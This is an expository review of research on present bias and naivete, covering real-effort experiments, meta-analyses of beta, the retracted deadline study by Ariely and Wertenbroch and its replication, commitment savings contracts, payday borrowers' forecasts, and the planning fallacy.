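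Reddinger tested the idea by having people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, count the zeros in rows of digits. Participants divided 360 rows between a Wednesday and the following Wednesday, at various exchange rates. They made these choices on the Monday before the first Wednesday and again on that Wednesday. In the ordinary version, each of ten choices had a 10 percent chance of taking effect. In another version, some participants knew on the first Wednesday that their next choice would definitely count.

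The estimated β was 0.895 in the ordinary version and 0.281 under certainty. The second estimate is imprecise (standard error 0.19) because that version had only one exchange rate and so at most two choices per person. It also relies on the ordinary version's estimates of δ and the shape of the effort cost. But even the top of its 95 percent confidence interval, about 0.65, is well below 0.895.

If the result holds up, most real-effort experiments have understated present bias, since everyday choices usually take effect for certain. Consistent with this, Carrera and colleagues estimated a β of only 0.55 for gym attendance, though unforeseen busy days could also have lowered that estimate. Reddinger didn't ask for forecasts, so it isn't clear whether people expect certainty to make them more impatient. If they don't expect this, they are even more naive than the experiments suggest. Someone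 with a β̂ of 0.95 anticipates 29 percent of their bias if their β is 0.83, but only 7 percent if it is 0.28.

### Pooled estimates

Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles in which people divided money or other rewards between dates. On average, people showed present bias, and the type of reward explained more of the variation between studies than any other factor. Imai and colleagues also found modest signs that researchers were more likely to report results showing present bias. Correcting for this reduced the difference between types of reward and, according to Reddinger, put the average β for work between 0.90 and 0.99.

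Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, covered 86 studies and a wider range of methods. They estimated a β of 0.938 for money after correcting for selective reporting. For other rewards they estimated 0.750 (95 percent confidence interval 0.643 to 0.857) and found no sign of selective reporting. Present bias was stronger for work than for money, but weaker than for things people consume. Reddinger reports that the average β for work in this analysis was 0.82, close to the estimates from Augenblick and Rabin and from Fedyk.

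Far fewer researchers have measured β̂. In the thesis *Partial naivety in present bias*, Wu (2021) found 10 papers on partial naivete to analyze, containing 47 estimates.

Uncertainty about β also limits how precisely these experiments can measure awareness. If β for work is 0.82, an error of 0.05 in β̂ changes the estimated share of present bias that people anticipate by 28 percentage points, but if β is 0.95, as the more cautious pooled estimates allow, the same error changes it by 100 points.

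## Self-imposed deadlines and other restrictions people choose

As with the gym contracts, only people who expect to lapse should want a self-imposed deadline. Suppose three papers are due on the last day of a course, and the teacher lets students commit to earlier dates, with a penalty for missing them. Students who don't expect to put the work off can hand the papers in early anyway, so an earlier deadline would only stop them from waiting for a quieter week.

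In the β-δ model, choosing a deadline implies that β̂ is below 1, but it doesn't show how far below or whether β̂ matches β. To find out, researchers look at the dates people choose. A student who sets a deadline too late to do much good apparently knows that they procrastinate but underestimates how much. That conclusion depends on knowing which dates would have been best, and the journal that published the most influential study of that question has retracted it.

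### The retracted experiments

Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, reported two main experiments. In the first, 99 professionals taking an executive course at MIT each had to write three short papers. One section of the course had evenly spaced deadlines. Students in the other set their own at the start and lost 1 percent of a paper's grade for each day it was late. They got no feedback until the end of the course, so handing papers in early had no advantage. Yet only 27 percent reportedly chose the last day for all three papers, and the average deadlines were 42, 26 and 10 days before the end. The average grade was about 89 in the section with imposed deadlines and about 86 in the section where students chose their own.

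In their second experiment, Ariely and Wertenbroch gave 60 people three weeks to proofread three meaningless texts, each containing 100 planted errors. Participants were paid 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day they were late. The group with weekly deadlines reportedly found an average of 136 errors, compared with 71 for the group with a single final deadline. Those who set their own deadlines came in between. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people know they procrastinate but don't set the best deadlines, and suggested partial naivete as one explanation.

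The data behind these results turned out to be unreliable. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) examined spreadsheets that the economist Kyle Hyndman had received from Ariely's email account in 2006. In the group with a single final deadline, 18 of the 20 people had found the same number of errors in each of the three texts as someone whose ID number was exactly ten away. People who found many errors in one text were hardly more likely to find many in the next. Only about 12 percent of the estimates of time spent were round numbers, although people usually give round estimates, such as 20 or 30 minutes.

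In *Part 2*, Simonsohn and colleagues describe a different problem with the course data. They could check the final grades of 49 students in the section with self-set deadlines, and 36 of those grades followed the same simple formula as in the other section. The other 13 differed from the formula's result by whole numbers, such as 10 or 20 points, and 12 of these differences favored the hypothesis that spreading out deadlines improves grades.

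These 13 grades matter most for the study of naivete. Ariely and Wertenbroch had reported that students who spread out their own deadlines did about as well as students with imposed ones, which suggested that the rest did worse because they had chosen bad dates. With the grades recalculated, the students who spread out their deadlines averaged 84.9, significantly below the 88.8 of the section with imposed deadlines. The data therefore no longer suggest that a poor choice of dates explains the lower grades.

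Simonsohn and colleagues concluded that someone had tampered with the data from both experiments. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, called the evidence convincing and asked for a retraction. *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on September 2, 2026. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) wrote that his records and memory weren't enough to answer the questions about the data. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, he later said in a video that the data can't be trusted and that he wasn't sure how this had happened.

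### The replication

In *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 people at an American university, doubling the payments and penalties. About nine in ten of those allowed to set deadlines did so, choosing dates that were on average about 12, 8 and 4 days before the end. But neither imposed nor self-set deadlines had a detectable effect on how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned.

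Even the group with weekly deadlines, which submitted the most work, turned in only 52 percent of the texts, whereas everyone in the original experiment had supposedly turned in everything. Hyndman and Bisin also chose their sample size to detect effects as large as the original ones, which were implausibly large. The replication therefore rules out the large benefit that Ariely and Wertenbroch reported, but deadlines could still help a little.

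Wertenbroch points out that the demand for deadlines replicated even though their benefits did not. But the dates people chose are harder to interpret as signs of self-knowledge. A 2024 draft describes a first run of the replication, in which the people who could set their own deadlines came to the laboratory in two groups of about 20. The Friday group set its first deadline an average of 12.6 days before the end, and the Tuesday group an average of 4.7 days, although the same staff had followed the same procedure. It seems unlikely that a difference in self-knowledge explains so large a gap.

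### Deadlines that cost the whole payment

People in the proofreading experiments could submit late work for a small penalty, but in an earlier field experiment by the same two economists, students who missed a deadline lost the entire payment for that task. Bisin and Hyndman (2020) describe that experiment in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*. They asked New York University students to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 words. Some had a week to do one list for $20, and others had two weeks to do up to three lists for $15 each.

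Fewer people wanted deadlines under these terms. Among students with one list, 31 percent set a deadline, often less than 12 hours before the final one. Among those with three lists, between 33 and 62 percent set a deadline for the first list, depending on the session. The table shows the share of tasks each group completed.

| Deadlines before the final one | One list | Three lists |
|---|---|---|
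| None | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| Imposed at even intervals | Not tested | 40.6% |
| Students could set their own | 57.1% | 36.8% |

Only one of these differences is statistically significant. Students with three lists completed fewer of them when they could set their own deadlines than when they had only the final deadline. Many started shortly before a deadline, made a mistake in the list and ran out of time to correct it. Students who gave up on one list usually didn't attempt the next.

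Bisin and Hyndman suggest that students were overconfident about finishing the lists, which made a deadline seem to carry little risk, and that they underestimated their own self-control when they had several tasks to do. The second mistake is the opposite of ordinary naivete, since these students would be expecting more lapses than they had.

The evidence for that second mistake is weak because it depends on the assumption that students who set deadlines have self-control problems. Bisin and Hyndman classified students as having present bias if their survey answers resembled those of students who had set deadlines. By this measure, students with present bias worked later than others when they had one list, but not when they had three. If some students set deadlines for other reasons, the classification is wrong. Those who set deadlines rated themselves as less conscientious, but they also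 had more assignments and spent more time socializing, so they may just have wanted help organizing a crowded schedule.

*Field and online experiments on self-control* (Burger, Charness and Lynham, 2011) also found that deadlines can do harm. Participants earned $95 if they spent 75 hours studying in a particular place over five weeks. Hyndman and Bisin report that over 60 percent succeeded when they could spread the hours as they liked, but only about 40 percent did when they also had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. The researchers imposed these weekly targets, so the result doesn't show whether participants were aware of their present bias, but it suggests that someone who knows themselves well might sensibly refuse such targets.

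### Penalties too weak to work

People who accept a restriction may still choose one that is too weak to change their behavior. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied this with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. All 913 participants came from low-income areas and got a free ordinary savings account and a personal savings plan. John also offered a random half of them a second account that committed them to regular deposits. They set their own penalty for falling behind, which would go to charity.

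Of those who received the offer, 27 percent accepted, and 55 percent of these defaulted, paying penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came right after people opened the account, so most defaulters had saved little. Even so, the offer increased average bank savings by 429 pesos, about three days' wages, after penalties, because the people who kept to their plans saved a lot.

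John's explanation is that partially naive people choose a penalty that would be strong enough for the person they expect to be. Suppose a deposit causes 100 units of displeasure now and brings 120 units of benefit later, and the person feels any penalty P immediately. With δ at 1, they make the deposit if

120β + P ≥ 100.

A person with a β of 0.6 needs a penalty of at least 28, but if their β̂ is 0.7, they think 16 is enough. They have a reason not to choose a larger one, because they might lose their income and have to pay it. When the deposit comes due, making it is worth only 72 + 16 = 88 to them, so they skip it and pay the penalty.

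The table compares three people with a β of 0.6, judged by the long-run criterion. It assumes that bad luck sometimes makes a deposit impossible.

| β̂ | Penalty they think they need | Average result if bad luck strikes one time in ten | Average result if bad luck strikes one time in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (sophisticated) | 28 | Signs and gains 15.2 | Declines: 0 |
| 0.7 (partially naive) | 16 | Signs and loses 16 | Signs and loses 16 |
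| 1 (naive) | None | Declines: 0 | Declines: 0 |

The naive person never saves but pays no penalty. The partially naive person doesn't save either, and loses 16, because they know enough about their present bias to sign the contract but too little to choose a penalty that would make them save. Even a tiny error can cause this. Someone with a β̂ of 0.61 would choose a penalty of 26.8, just short of the 28 they need, and lose all of it.

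When bad luck often keeps people from making the deposit, a sophisticated person declines the contract because a penalty large enough to make them save would cost them too much. Only a partially naive person signs, because they misjudge their own present bias and think a small penalty will be enough. Accepting the contract is then a sign of partial naivete.

John's data fit this pattern. John measured sophistication by combining people's time inconsistency with how tempted they said they felt. Among equally time-inconsistent people, the more sophisticated were less likely to open the account, but when they did open it, they chose larger penalties and defaulted less. Most people either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the plan, and John argues that bad luck alone would not produce such a sharp split. But people who were too optimistic about their income could also sign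 up and then default, and some people may have given in to the bank's marketing.

Failing to complete a plan doesn't always mean the contract was harmful. John cites an earlier experiment in the Philippines in which smokers could deposit money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Of those who signed up, 66 percent failed. Still, offering the contract raised the share of smokers who quit by 3 percentage points, and some of those who failed may have benefited from trying.

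### Choosing more than once

Data-entry workers in a study by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) did better than the savers in John's experiment. The workers could choose a contract that penalized them for low output but paid no more for high output. John calls their success in meeting their targets a notable exception among studies where follow-through is often well below 50 percent. The researchers had set large penalties, and the workers chose cautious targets. In the savings example, the partially naive person would also have succeeded if the bank had fixed the penalty at 28 or more.

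According to Carrera and colleagues, workers who showed more time inconsistency were more likely to choose the contracts, but only after repeated exposure to them. Early choices seem to have been partly mistakes. Workers may have later learned how the contracts worked, how they themselves behaved, or both. Either way, a single offer of an unfamiliar contract is a poor test of awareness. John also let savers order the account for a second round, and their responses suggested that many had signed up by mistake the first time.

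### Why aware people decline and unaware people accept

Uncertainty can lead sophisticated people to decline a deadline, just as it can lead them to decline a contract to exercise. Suppose someone has two weeks to finish a task, and the effort it takes in the first week is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. In the second week, the range is 2 units higher, from 2 to 12. The person learns each week's effort only when that week arrives. Before the first week, they can set a deadline that forces them to finish that week, for an average effort of 5.

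Without the deadline, they would do the task in the first week only if the effort was less than β times 7, where 7 is the average effort in the second week. The table shows how much effort different people would expect the task to take if they set no deadline.

| Person | Expected effort without a deadline | Sets the deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 4.55 | No |
| Sophisticated, β = 0.8 | 4.65 | No |
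| Sophisticated, β = 0.5 | 5.16 | Yes |
| Naive, β = 0.5 | 4.55 | No |

The sophisticated person with a β of 0.8 loses less by sometimes putting the task off than by having to do it in a bad first week. Anyone with a β̂ above about 0.57 declines the deadline, whether sophisticated or naive. If waiting didn't make the task harder, nobody would want the deadline, however strong their present bias. Carrera and colleagues prove more generally that even moderate uncertainty should leave little demand for commitment contracts.

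The deadline experiments and many others found so much demand for restrictions that some people probably accept them for reasons other than awareness of their own present bias. They may misunderstand the offer or want to please the researcher, as may be true of the gym members who accepted contracts both to exercise more and to exercise less. Overconfidence can also lead people to accept restrictions. A student who is certain of finishing a list by Tuesday sees no harm in a Tuesday deadline, so they may agree to one even if they think they don't need it.

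If demand for restrictions mainly reflected people's awareness of their present bias, those with a stronger bias should usually want restrictions more, since they have more to foresee. Carrera and colleagues list some studies that found this, including the one of data-entry workers, and others that found a weak or negative relationship. In one savings experiment, women whose choices about money showed present bias were more likely to want a restricted account. Women whose choices about rice or ice cream showed present bias were no more likely to want one, and neither measure predicted demand among men.

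Charging for a restriction should discourage some of the people who accept out of politeness. John cites an experiment by Schilbach in which people could make their payments depend on passing an alcohol test. When the choice was free, 49 percent took it, and when it meant giving up money, 32 percent still did. The choice to give up money is better evidence that people foresee their lapses, though it doesn't show how much of their present bias they anticipated.

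## Payday borrowers' forecasts of their own borrowing

A payday loan is a small loan that comes due on the borrower's next payday, usually in about two weeks. The typical charge is $15 for every $100, which amounts to 391 percent a year for someone who keeps borrowing. Many borrowers repay on payday, find that too little money is left to last until the next one, and take out another loan for the same amount. In Indiana, where state law sets slightly lower charges on larger loans, borrowing $400 costs $57 each time. After five loans in a row, the borrower has spent $285 on charges and still owes the original $400.

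Critics call this a debt trap, and often assume that borrowers don't expect it. Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, tested that assumption by comparing borrowers' forecasts with their later loans. The detailed figures come from the September 2020 draft, which reached the same main conclusions as the published version.

### Forecasts for the next eight weeks

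From January to March 2019, recruiters in 41 Indiana shops of a large payday lender asked customers to complete a survey on a tablet. Customers stated the chance, in steps of 10 percentage points, that they would take out another payday loan from any lender within eight weeks. Indiana lenders must report every loan to a statewide database, so the researchers could also see customers' loans from rival lenders.

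The 1,205 people who gave valid answers put their chance of borrowing again at 70 percent on average. In a randomly chosen control group, 74 percent borrowed again. People who had taken out three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, about a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance by 20 points. The rest were right on average.

This result surprised experts. Before releasing it, Allcott and colleagues surveyed 103 of them, about two thirds of whom were academic economists. They told them that about 70 percent of borrowers would borrow again and asked what borrowers themselves would predict. The average guess was 40 percent, so the experts expected borrowers to underestimate by 30 points.

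An accurate average can hide individual errors that cancel out. Looking back, 36 percent of borrowers said they had taken out payday loans more often than they expected, 25 percent said less often, and 39 percent said about as often, so their past errors leaned only slightly toward optimism. The forecasts also helped distinguish between individuals, since borrowers who stated a higher chance of borrowing again were more likely to do so.

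*Assessing the Optimism of Payday Loan Borrowers* (Mann 2013) had already compared borrowers' forecasts with their records and found that about 60 percent accurately predicted when they would finally be free of payday debt. Allcott and colleagues point out that Mann counted a forecast as accurate if it was within three days, and didn't test whether borrowers were too optimistic on average. Mann's sample also excluded anyone who had borrowed in the previous 30 days, so it left out people in the middle of a long run of loans.

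### A reward for staying out of debt

An accurate forecast doesn't by itself show that someone knows about their present bias. A person without present bias who runs short every month would also correctly expect to borrow again.

Allcott and colleagues therefore offered some borrowers $100, payable about 12 weeks later, if they took out no payday loans for eight weeks. Everyone in the survey estimated their chance of borrowing if offered this reward, and chose between the reward and various guaranteed sums. On average, they expected the reward to lower their chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 percent. As with the gym payments, someone who expected no present bias would value the reward at about $40, halfway between the $30 they would expect to earn without changing their behavior and the $50 they would expect after changing it. Borrowers valued it at $52, which is $12, or 30 percent, above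 that $40. This difference is their behavior-change premium.

The true premium is probably larger, because anyone who saw no need for an incentive to stop borrowing should have valued the reward at less than $40. The reward was risky, and the same people disliked risk, valuing a coin flip for $100 at only $42. It would also pay out only if they had managed without a loan, when they would need the money less.

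The premium leads to an estimate of β̂. If risk doesn't matter, the formula is

premium = (1 − β̂) × (next debt + $50) × expected fall in the chance of borrowing

The next debt is what the borrower would owe after taking out another loan. For the average loan of $373, it is about $426 including the charge. The $50 is half the reward, which the borrower would also lose by borrowing, and adding it to the debt gives about $476. With a premium of $12 and an expected fall of 0.2, 1 − β̂ is 12/(0.2 × 476), or about 0.13, so β̂ is about 0.87.

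β can then be calculated from the forecasting error. Borrowers thought that $100 would change their chance of borrowing by 20 percentage points, so an error of 4 points is equivalent to $20. They gave a future debt of $426 only the weight they had expected to give a debt of $406, so β × 426 = β̂ × 406, which puts β at about 0.83.

Taking risk aversion into account lowers both numbers. The table shows estimates without risk aversion and with the level inferred from the coin-flip answers. The last column follows from the two before it.

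| Borrowers | Risk aversion | β̂ | β | Share of present bias anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 0.87 | 0.83 | 76% |
| All | As in the coin flip | 0.76 | 0.74 | 92% |
| Three or fewer recent loans | None | 0.92 | 0.73 | 30% |
| Three or fewer recent loans | As in the coin flip | 0.78 | 0.70 | 73% |
| Four or more recent loans | None | 0.86 | 0.86 | 100% |
| Four or more recent loans | As in the coin flip | 0.75 | 0.75 | 100% |

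Experienced borrowers are estimated to be fully sophisticated either way, but the result for less experienced borrowers is much less certain. If they anticipated 30 percent of their present bias, they were about as naive as the gym members in the experiment by Carrera and colleagues, who anticipated 36 percent, while 73 percent would make them far more aware. As with the gym estimates, the table's figures for these borrowers are too low if part of the forecasting error had another cause, such as underestimating how tight money would be.

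Borrowers expected the reward to reduce their borrowing by 20 percentage points, but it fell by only 3.8, and experienced borrowers predicted this no better than new ones. Some people may have forgotten the offer. Recipients claimed only 44 percent of the $100 gift cards, compared with 76 percent of the $10 cards they got for taking the survey. Others may have underestimated how much their need for money would vary, or told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear.

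Allcott and colleagues reasonably leave this error out of their estimate of naivete because the reward was so unusual, but the error still suggests a narrower reading of the accurate forecasts. Someone who has borrowed on every payday for months can predict another loan from that pattern without understanding why they keep borrowing or what would make them stop.

Allcott and colleagues also recalculated the estimates in case borrowers had exaggerated the reward's effect, assuming that they believed in only half the effect they reported. With the coin-flip level of risk aversion, β̂ falls from 0.76 to 0.54 and β falls to about 0.51. Borrowers still anticipate more than 90 percent of their present bias, so the possible exaggeration makes the strength of that bias more uncertain than their awareness of it.

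### How people foresee a lapse and still lapse

A correct forecast doesn't change how heavily a person weighs the present when payday comes. Suppose another loan would hurt as much on the following payday as losing $425. Managing without the loan could feel like losing anything from $240 to $640, with each amount equally likely, depending on car repairs and hours of work.

In advance, the borrower wants another loan only if going without it would feel worse than losing $425, which happens 54 percent of the time. On payday, with a β of 0.8, they borrow whenever going without would feel worse than losing 0.8 × 425 = $340, which happens 75 percent of the time. Sophisticated and naive borrowers both borrow 75 percent of the time, but the sophisticated borrower forecasts 75 percent and the naive one forecasts 54 percent.

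Awareness of one's own present bias helps somewhat when one loan can lead to many more, because a naive borrower thinks each new loan will be the last. When Allcott and colleagues simulated borrowers with a β of 0.74, fully naive borrowers borrowed again after 85 percent of loans and sophisticated borrowers after 76 percent. Borrowers without present bias did so after about 42 percent, so awareness removed a small part of the extra borrowing.

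To do better, a sophisticated borrower needs some way to influence their later choice. Many borrowers wanted one, with 54 percent saying they would "very much" like extra motivation to avoid payday debt and another 36 percent saying "somewhat." Yet only 28 percent thought a law against borrowing on more than three paydays in a row would be good for them. These answers are compatible, since a reward for avoiding debt, unlike a law, leaves people free to borrow in a really bad month.

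### Borrowers missing from the survey

Of the 13,191 people who took out loans in the shops on survey days, 2,236 agreed to take part. Allcott and colleagues excluded people who failed comprehension or attention checks, made inconsistent choices, or valued the $100 reward or the coin flip at $160 or more, which left 1,205. Those remaining had similar incomes and loan sizes to the other customers, and the forecasts were about as accurate when the researchers put the excluded people back in.

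A bigger concern is that the survey, which ran for two weeks in each shop, overrepresents frequent borrowers. Someone who borrows every two weeks would almost certainly have come in then, while someone who borrows once a year would have had about a 1 in 26 chance. The four-point error therefore mostly describes regular customers. The 20-point error is probably a better guide for people deciding whether to take out their first loan.

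The lender also refuses customers with unpaid loans, so the regulars couldn't include anyone who had defaulted and never repaid. *Payday Loans, Uncertainty, and Discounting* (Skiba and Tobacman 2008) uses records that include such people, from a company that made payday loans in Texas between 2000 and 2004. More than half of its borrowers defaulted within a year of their first loan. By the time they defaulted, these borrowers had on average paid charges on five loans, totaling 90 percent of the amount they originally borrowed.

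Borrowers who will eventually default would save on charges by defaulting early. Early default also shuts them out of further payday loans, which a sophisticated person might welcome as a form of commitment. But the bounced-check fees, calls from the lender and shame are immediate, so a naive person may keep putting off default.

For example, suppose someone owes $300, the charge for another two weeks is $54, and defaulting feels like losing $200. With a β of 0.5, paying the charge now and defaulting next payday feels like losing 54 + 0.5 × 200 = $154, which is less than $200, so they wait. A naive person makes the same calculation every payday, and after five of them has paid $270 in charges, or 90 percent of the loan. A sophisticated person would wait two paydays at most, because they would see that waiting three feels like losing $208, which is worse than defaulting now.

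Skiba and Tobacman fitted several models to the records. To match the records without present bias, borrowers would have to discount the future so steeply that a year from now had a weight of about 0.005. Sophisticated borrowers would default about twice as often as real borrowers did. Naive borrowers with a β of about 0.5 came closer to the observed mix of frequent borrowing and late default, although they didn't fit better on every measure.

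Inferring beliefs from the timing of default is risky, for the reasons Heidhues and Strack give. Allcott and colleagues suggest that a person without present bias might keep paying charges in the hope of a windfall, then default when it doesn't arrive. Direct forecasts are better evidence, but the Indiana forecasts came mostly from people still in good standing with their lender, so they don't show what the Texas defaulters expected. Both results could be right if the people who default are unusually naive.

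Another study of Texas borrowers is similarly ambiguous. Carter, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Time to Repay or Time to Delay?*, used a rule that loans had to last at least seven days. Someone who borrowed seven days before payday had to repay on that payday, while someone who borrowed a day later had until the following one, at the same charge. Borrowers with more time repaid in almost the same pattern as the others, only a few weeks later, even though the extra time should have reduced their need for further loans. Naive borrowers might behave this way, but so might people who follow a rule of thumb about when to repay.

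### Telling borrowers what loans cost

If new borrowers are naive, better information might lead them to borrow less. Bertrand and Morse (2011), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tested this in payday lenders' shops by printing information on borrowers' cash envelopes. One version, which showed how the dollar charges add up when a borrower keeps renewing a loan, reduced the number of people taking out payday loans by 11 percent over the next four months.

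The version with dollar charges also reduced the amount borrowed by $55 per pay cycle, or 23 percent, according to *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States*, a summary by the research center J-PAL. A version about annual interest rates reduced it by $38, and one about how often borrowers typically renew reduced it by $28.

Allcott and colleagues see these results as consistent with naivete among new borrowers, but the pattern across the versions fits that explanation only loosely. Naive borrowers most need to know how often they are likely to renew, yet the version with that information had the smallest effect. The most effective version mainly added up the charges for borrowers, so part of what it corrected may have been their failure to do so themselves. However, borrowers may have assumed that figures about typical customers didn't apply to them,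 just as Fedyk's participants recognized present bias in other people but not in themselves.

Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) points out that lenders could respond to a permanent disclosure rule by changing how they sell loans. The experiment gave them no reason to do so. Allcott and colleagues cite later research that found material effects when Texas introduced such disclosures statewide.

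### Bans and limits on repeat borrowing

By 2019, 18 US states had effectively banned payday loans. To estimate how such rules affect borrowers, Allcott and colleagues built a model in which a person chooses how much to borrow and then, on each payday, repays, pays the charge to borrow again, or defaults. The pain of repaying varies randomly from payday to payday. They set β at 0.74 and β̂ at 0.77, and chose the other values to match actual loan sizes and rates of repeat borrowing and default.

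The table shows borrowers' welfare by the long-run criterion. A score of 100 is the benefit that people without present bias would get from payday loans of up to $500. The two columns are based on different assumptions about how strongly demand for loans responds to their cost.

| Rule | Demand responds less to cost | Demand responds more to cost |
|---|---|---|
| Loans up to $500 | 95.9 | 88.8 |
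| Loans up to $400 | 88.7 | 80.4 |
| Loans up to $500, with repayment by the third payday | 97.4 | 92.8 |
| Ban that pushes borrowers to loans with a 25% charge | 90.3 | 74.6 |
| Ban on all such credit | 0 | 0 |

In this model, bans and tighter caps harm borrowers by cutting off loans that they value even by the long-run criterion. A limit on repeat borrowing helps a little because it makes people repay sooner, as they wanted to when they took out the loan.

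The losses from present bias are small because the cost of repaying varies, so even a naive borrower eventually has a good month and repays. Allcott and colleagues calculate that with a β of 0.74, a β̂ of 0.76 and a 75 percent chance of borrowing again, present bias makes repaying a loan at most 29 percent more costly. In that worst case, the borrower would expect a 22 percent increase.

The case for limiting repeat borrowing depends heavily on naivete. Allcott and colleagues also ran the model with a β of 0.63 and a β̂ of 0.86, based on the experts' guesses, so that borrowers would anticipate only 38 percent of their bias. When demand responds more to cost, these borrowers' score is only 47.0 under the $500 cap, and the repayment limit raises it to 88.3. A total ban would still leave them worse off. But they would take out another loan 91 percent of the time, more often than real borrowers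 do.

Other assumptions reverse the result for limits on repeat borrowing. If repaying is very painful in some months and nearly painless in others, people borrow again in the painful months and repay in the rest, almost regardless of present bias. Every rule in the model then lowers welfare, including this limit. Allcott and colleagues advise against relying on the exact welfare estimates.

They also say that most regulation would look worse if what people want on payday counted for more than it does under the long-run criterion. Their model assumes that a repayment limit doesn't lead people to borrow on more separate occasions, and it leaves out mistakes unrelated to present bias. It applies to markets where loan sizes are already capped and lenders must disclose their charges, so it doesn't support removing those rules.

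The model also treats interest rates as fixed and mostly treats borrowers as alike. *High-Cost Consumer Credit* (Saldain, 2025) relaxes both assumptions, using the Indiana valuations of the $100 reward and records of 100 million payday loans in Florida. In Saldain's model, lenders set each household's terms according to its risk of default, and only some households struggle with temptation. Saldain estimates that about a third of people who use high-cost loans struggle with it. Limits on loan size benefit those with higher incomes by up to 0.5 percent of their consumption, because lenders would otherwise let them borrow too much. Those with lower incomes lose up to 0.1 percent, because lenders already restrict how much they can borrow and a further limit mainly hurts them in bad months.

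Saldain's estimate of one third may be too low if many borrowers are naive. Saldain identifies people with self-control problems by the high value they put on a reward for not borrowing, so fully naive borrowers would be counted as having no problem.

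## Estimates of how long a task will take

The Indiana borrowers only had to predict whether they would borrow again, but someone who promises a report has to predict when it will be done. That date can be wrong for reasons unrelated to self-control, such as the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect a task to take less time than similar tasks took before.

Suppose two people each promise a report by the 10th. Each report takes 10 hours, and each person can spend an hour and a half on it every evening. One thinks the report will take 6 hours, or four evenings, so starts on the 7th. The other correctly expects 10 hours, or seven evenings, and plans to start on the 4th, but puts it off until the 7th.

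| | Misjudges the work | Starts late |
|---|---|---|
| Expected hours | 6 | 10 |
| Planned evenings | 7th to 10th | 4th to 10th |
| Actual hours | 10 | 10 |
| Actual evenings | 7th to 13th | 7th to 13th |

Suppose one person underestimates how many hours a task will take, while another estimates the hours correctly but wrongly expects to start sooner. Both finish three days late, and a diary of their work would be identical. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask beforehand how many hours the work will take and when it will begin. In many studies, researchers ask only for the expected finishing date.

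Someone could also estimate the hours correctly and start on the 4th, but lose three evenings to car trouble and visitors. That person was too optimistic about their free time.

### Theses and a one-hour tutorial

The best-known experiments on the planning fallacy are in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994). In one, 37 psychology students predicted when they would submit their honors theses. On average, the 33 who finished had predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it could, students predicted an average of 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished by their own worst-case date. The forecasts were still informative, since students who predicted later dates tended to finish later (a correlation of 0.77).

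A thesis can run late because the student misjudged the work, started late or had busy weeks, and these forecasts don't separate those causes. In another of the experiments, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour. The students had one or two weeks to finish it but couldn't do so on the first day. Those who got no further instructions expected to finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. Underestimating an hour's work by half would delay a student by only half an hour, so most of them must have started the tutorial later than they expected, whether because of present bias, other demands or forgetting.

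Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who named the planning fallacy in 1979, thought people concentrate on their plan for the task at hand and neglect how long similar tasks took. When Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment, on average 71 percent of the students' thoughts were about their plans, 7 percent about past experience and 3 percent about possible problems.

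The tutorial experiment tested whether thinking about the past would make predictions more accurate. Before predicting, one group recalled how long before deadlines they usually finished their assignments. Another group did the same, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they behaved as usual, and described how that might happen.

| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time | Average size of error, in days |
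|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recall before predicting | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Connected the past to the tutorial | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Recalling the past made little difference by itself. When students also connected it to the tutorial, their forecasts were no longer too optimistic on average, but individual forecasts were no more accurate because some students became too pessimistic. This group also didn't finish any earlier. Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise may have worked just by making students imagine slower progress, since no group did that without also recalling the past.

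### Misremembered durations

In 2005, the psychologists Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie argued instead that people do rely on past experience, but remember tasks as having taken less time than they did. Someone who remembers a 10-hour report as having taken 6 hours will expect the next one to take 6 hours too.

Two findings are better explained by biased memory of how long past tasks took than by neglect of the past. Roy and Christenfeld (2007), in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, found that people did not underestimate tasks that were new to them. If people underestimated because they ignored their experience, they should underestimate new tasks at least as much as familiar ones. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks lasting 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate tasks of less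 than two minutes and underestimate long ones, both when remembering and when predicting. General optimism would not explain why they overestimated the short tasks.

These experiments are about how long people spend on a task, while Buehler and colleagues studied when people finish it. Faulty memory doesn't explain well why the students finished the tutorial later than they predicted. They remembered usually finishing assignments 1.3 days before the deadline, but they finished the tutorial about 3 days before a one-week deadline and 5 days before a two-week one. Forecasts based on those memories would have been too pessimistic.

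### Forecasts for other people

If people misjudge the work itself, they should also misjudge how long it will take someone else. Roy, Christenfeld and Jones (2013), in *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration*, compared people who did a task with people who watched, and concluded that errors in estimating its duration didn't seem to come from being involved in it. By contrast, Fedyk's laboratory experiment showed that people can be naive about their own present bias without being naive about other people's.

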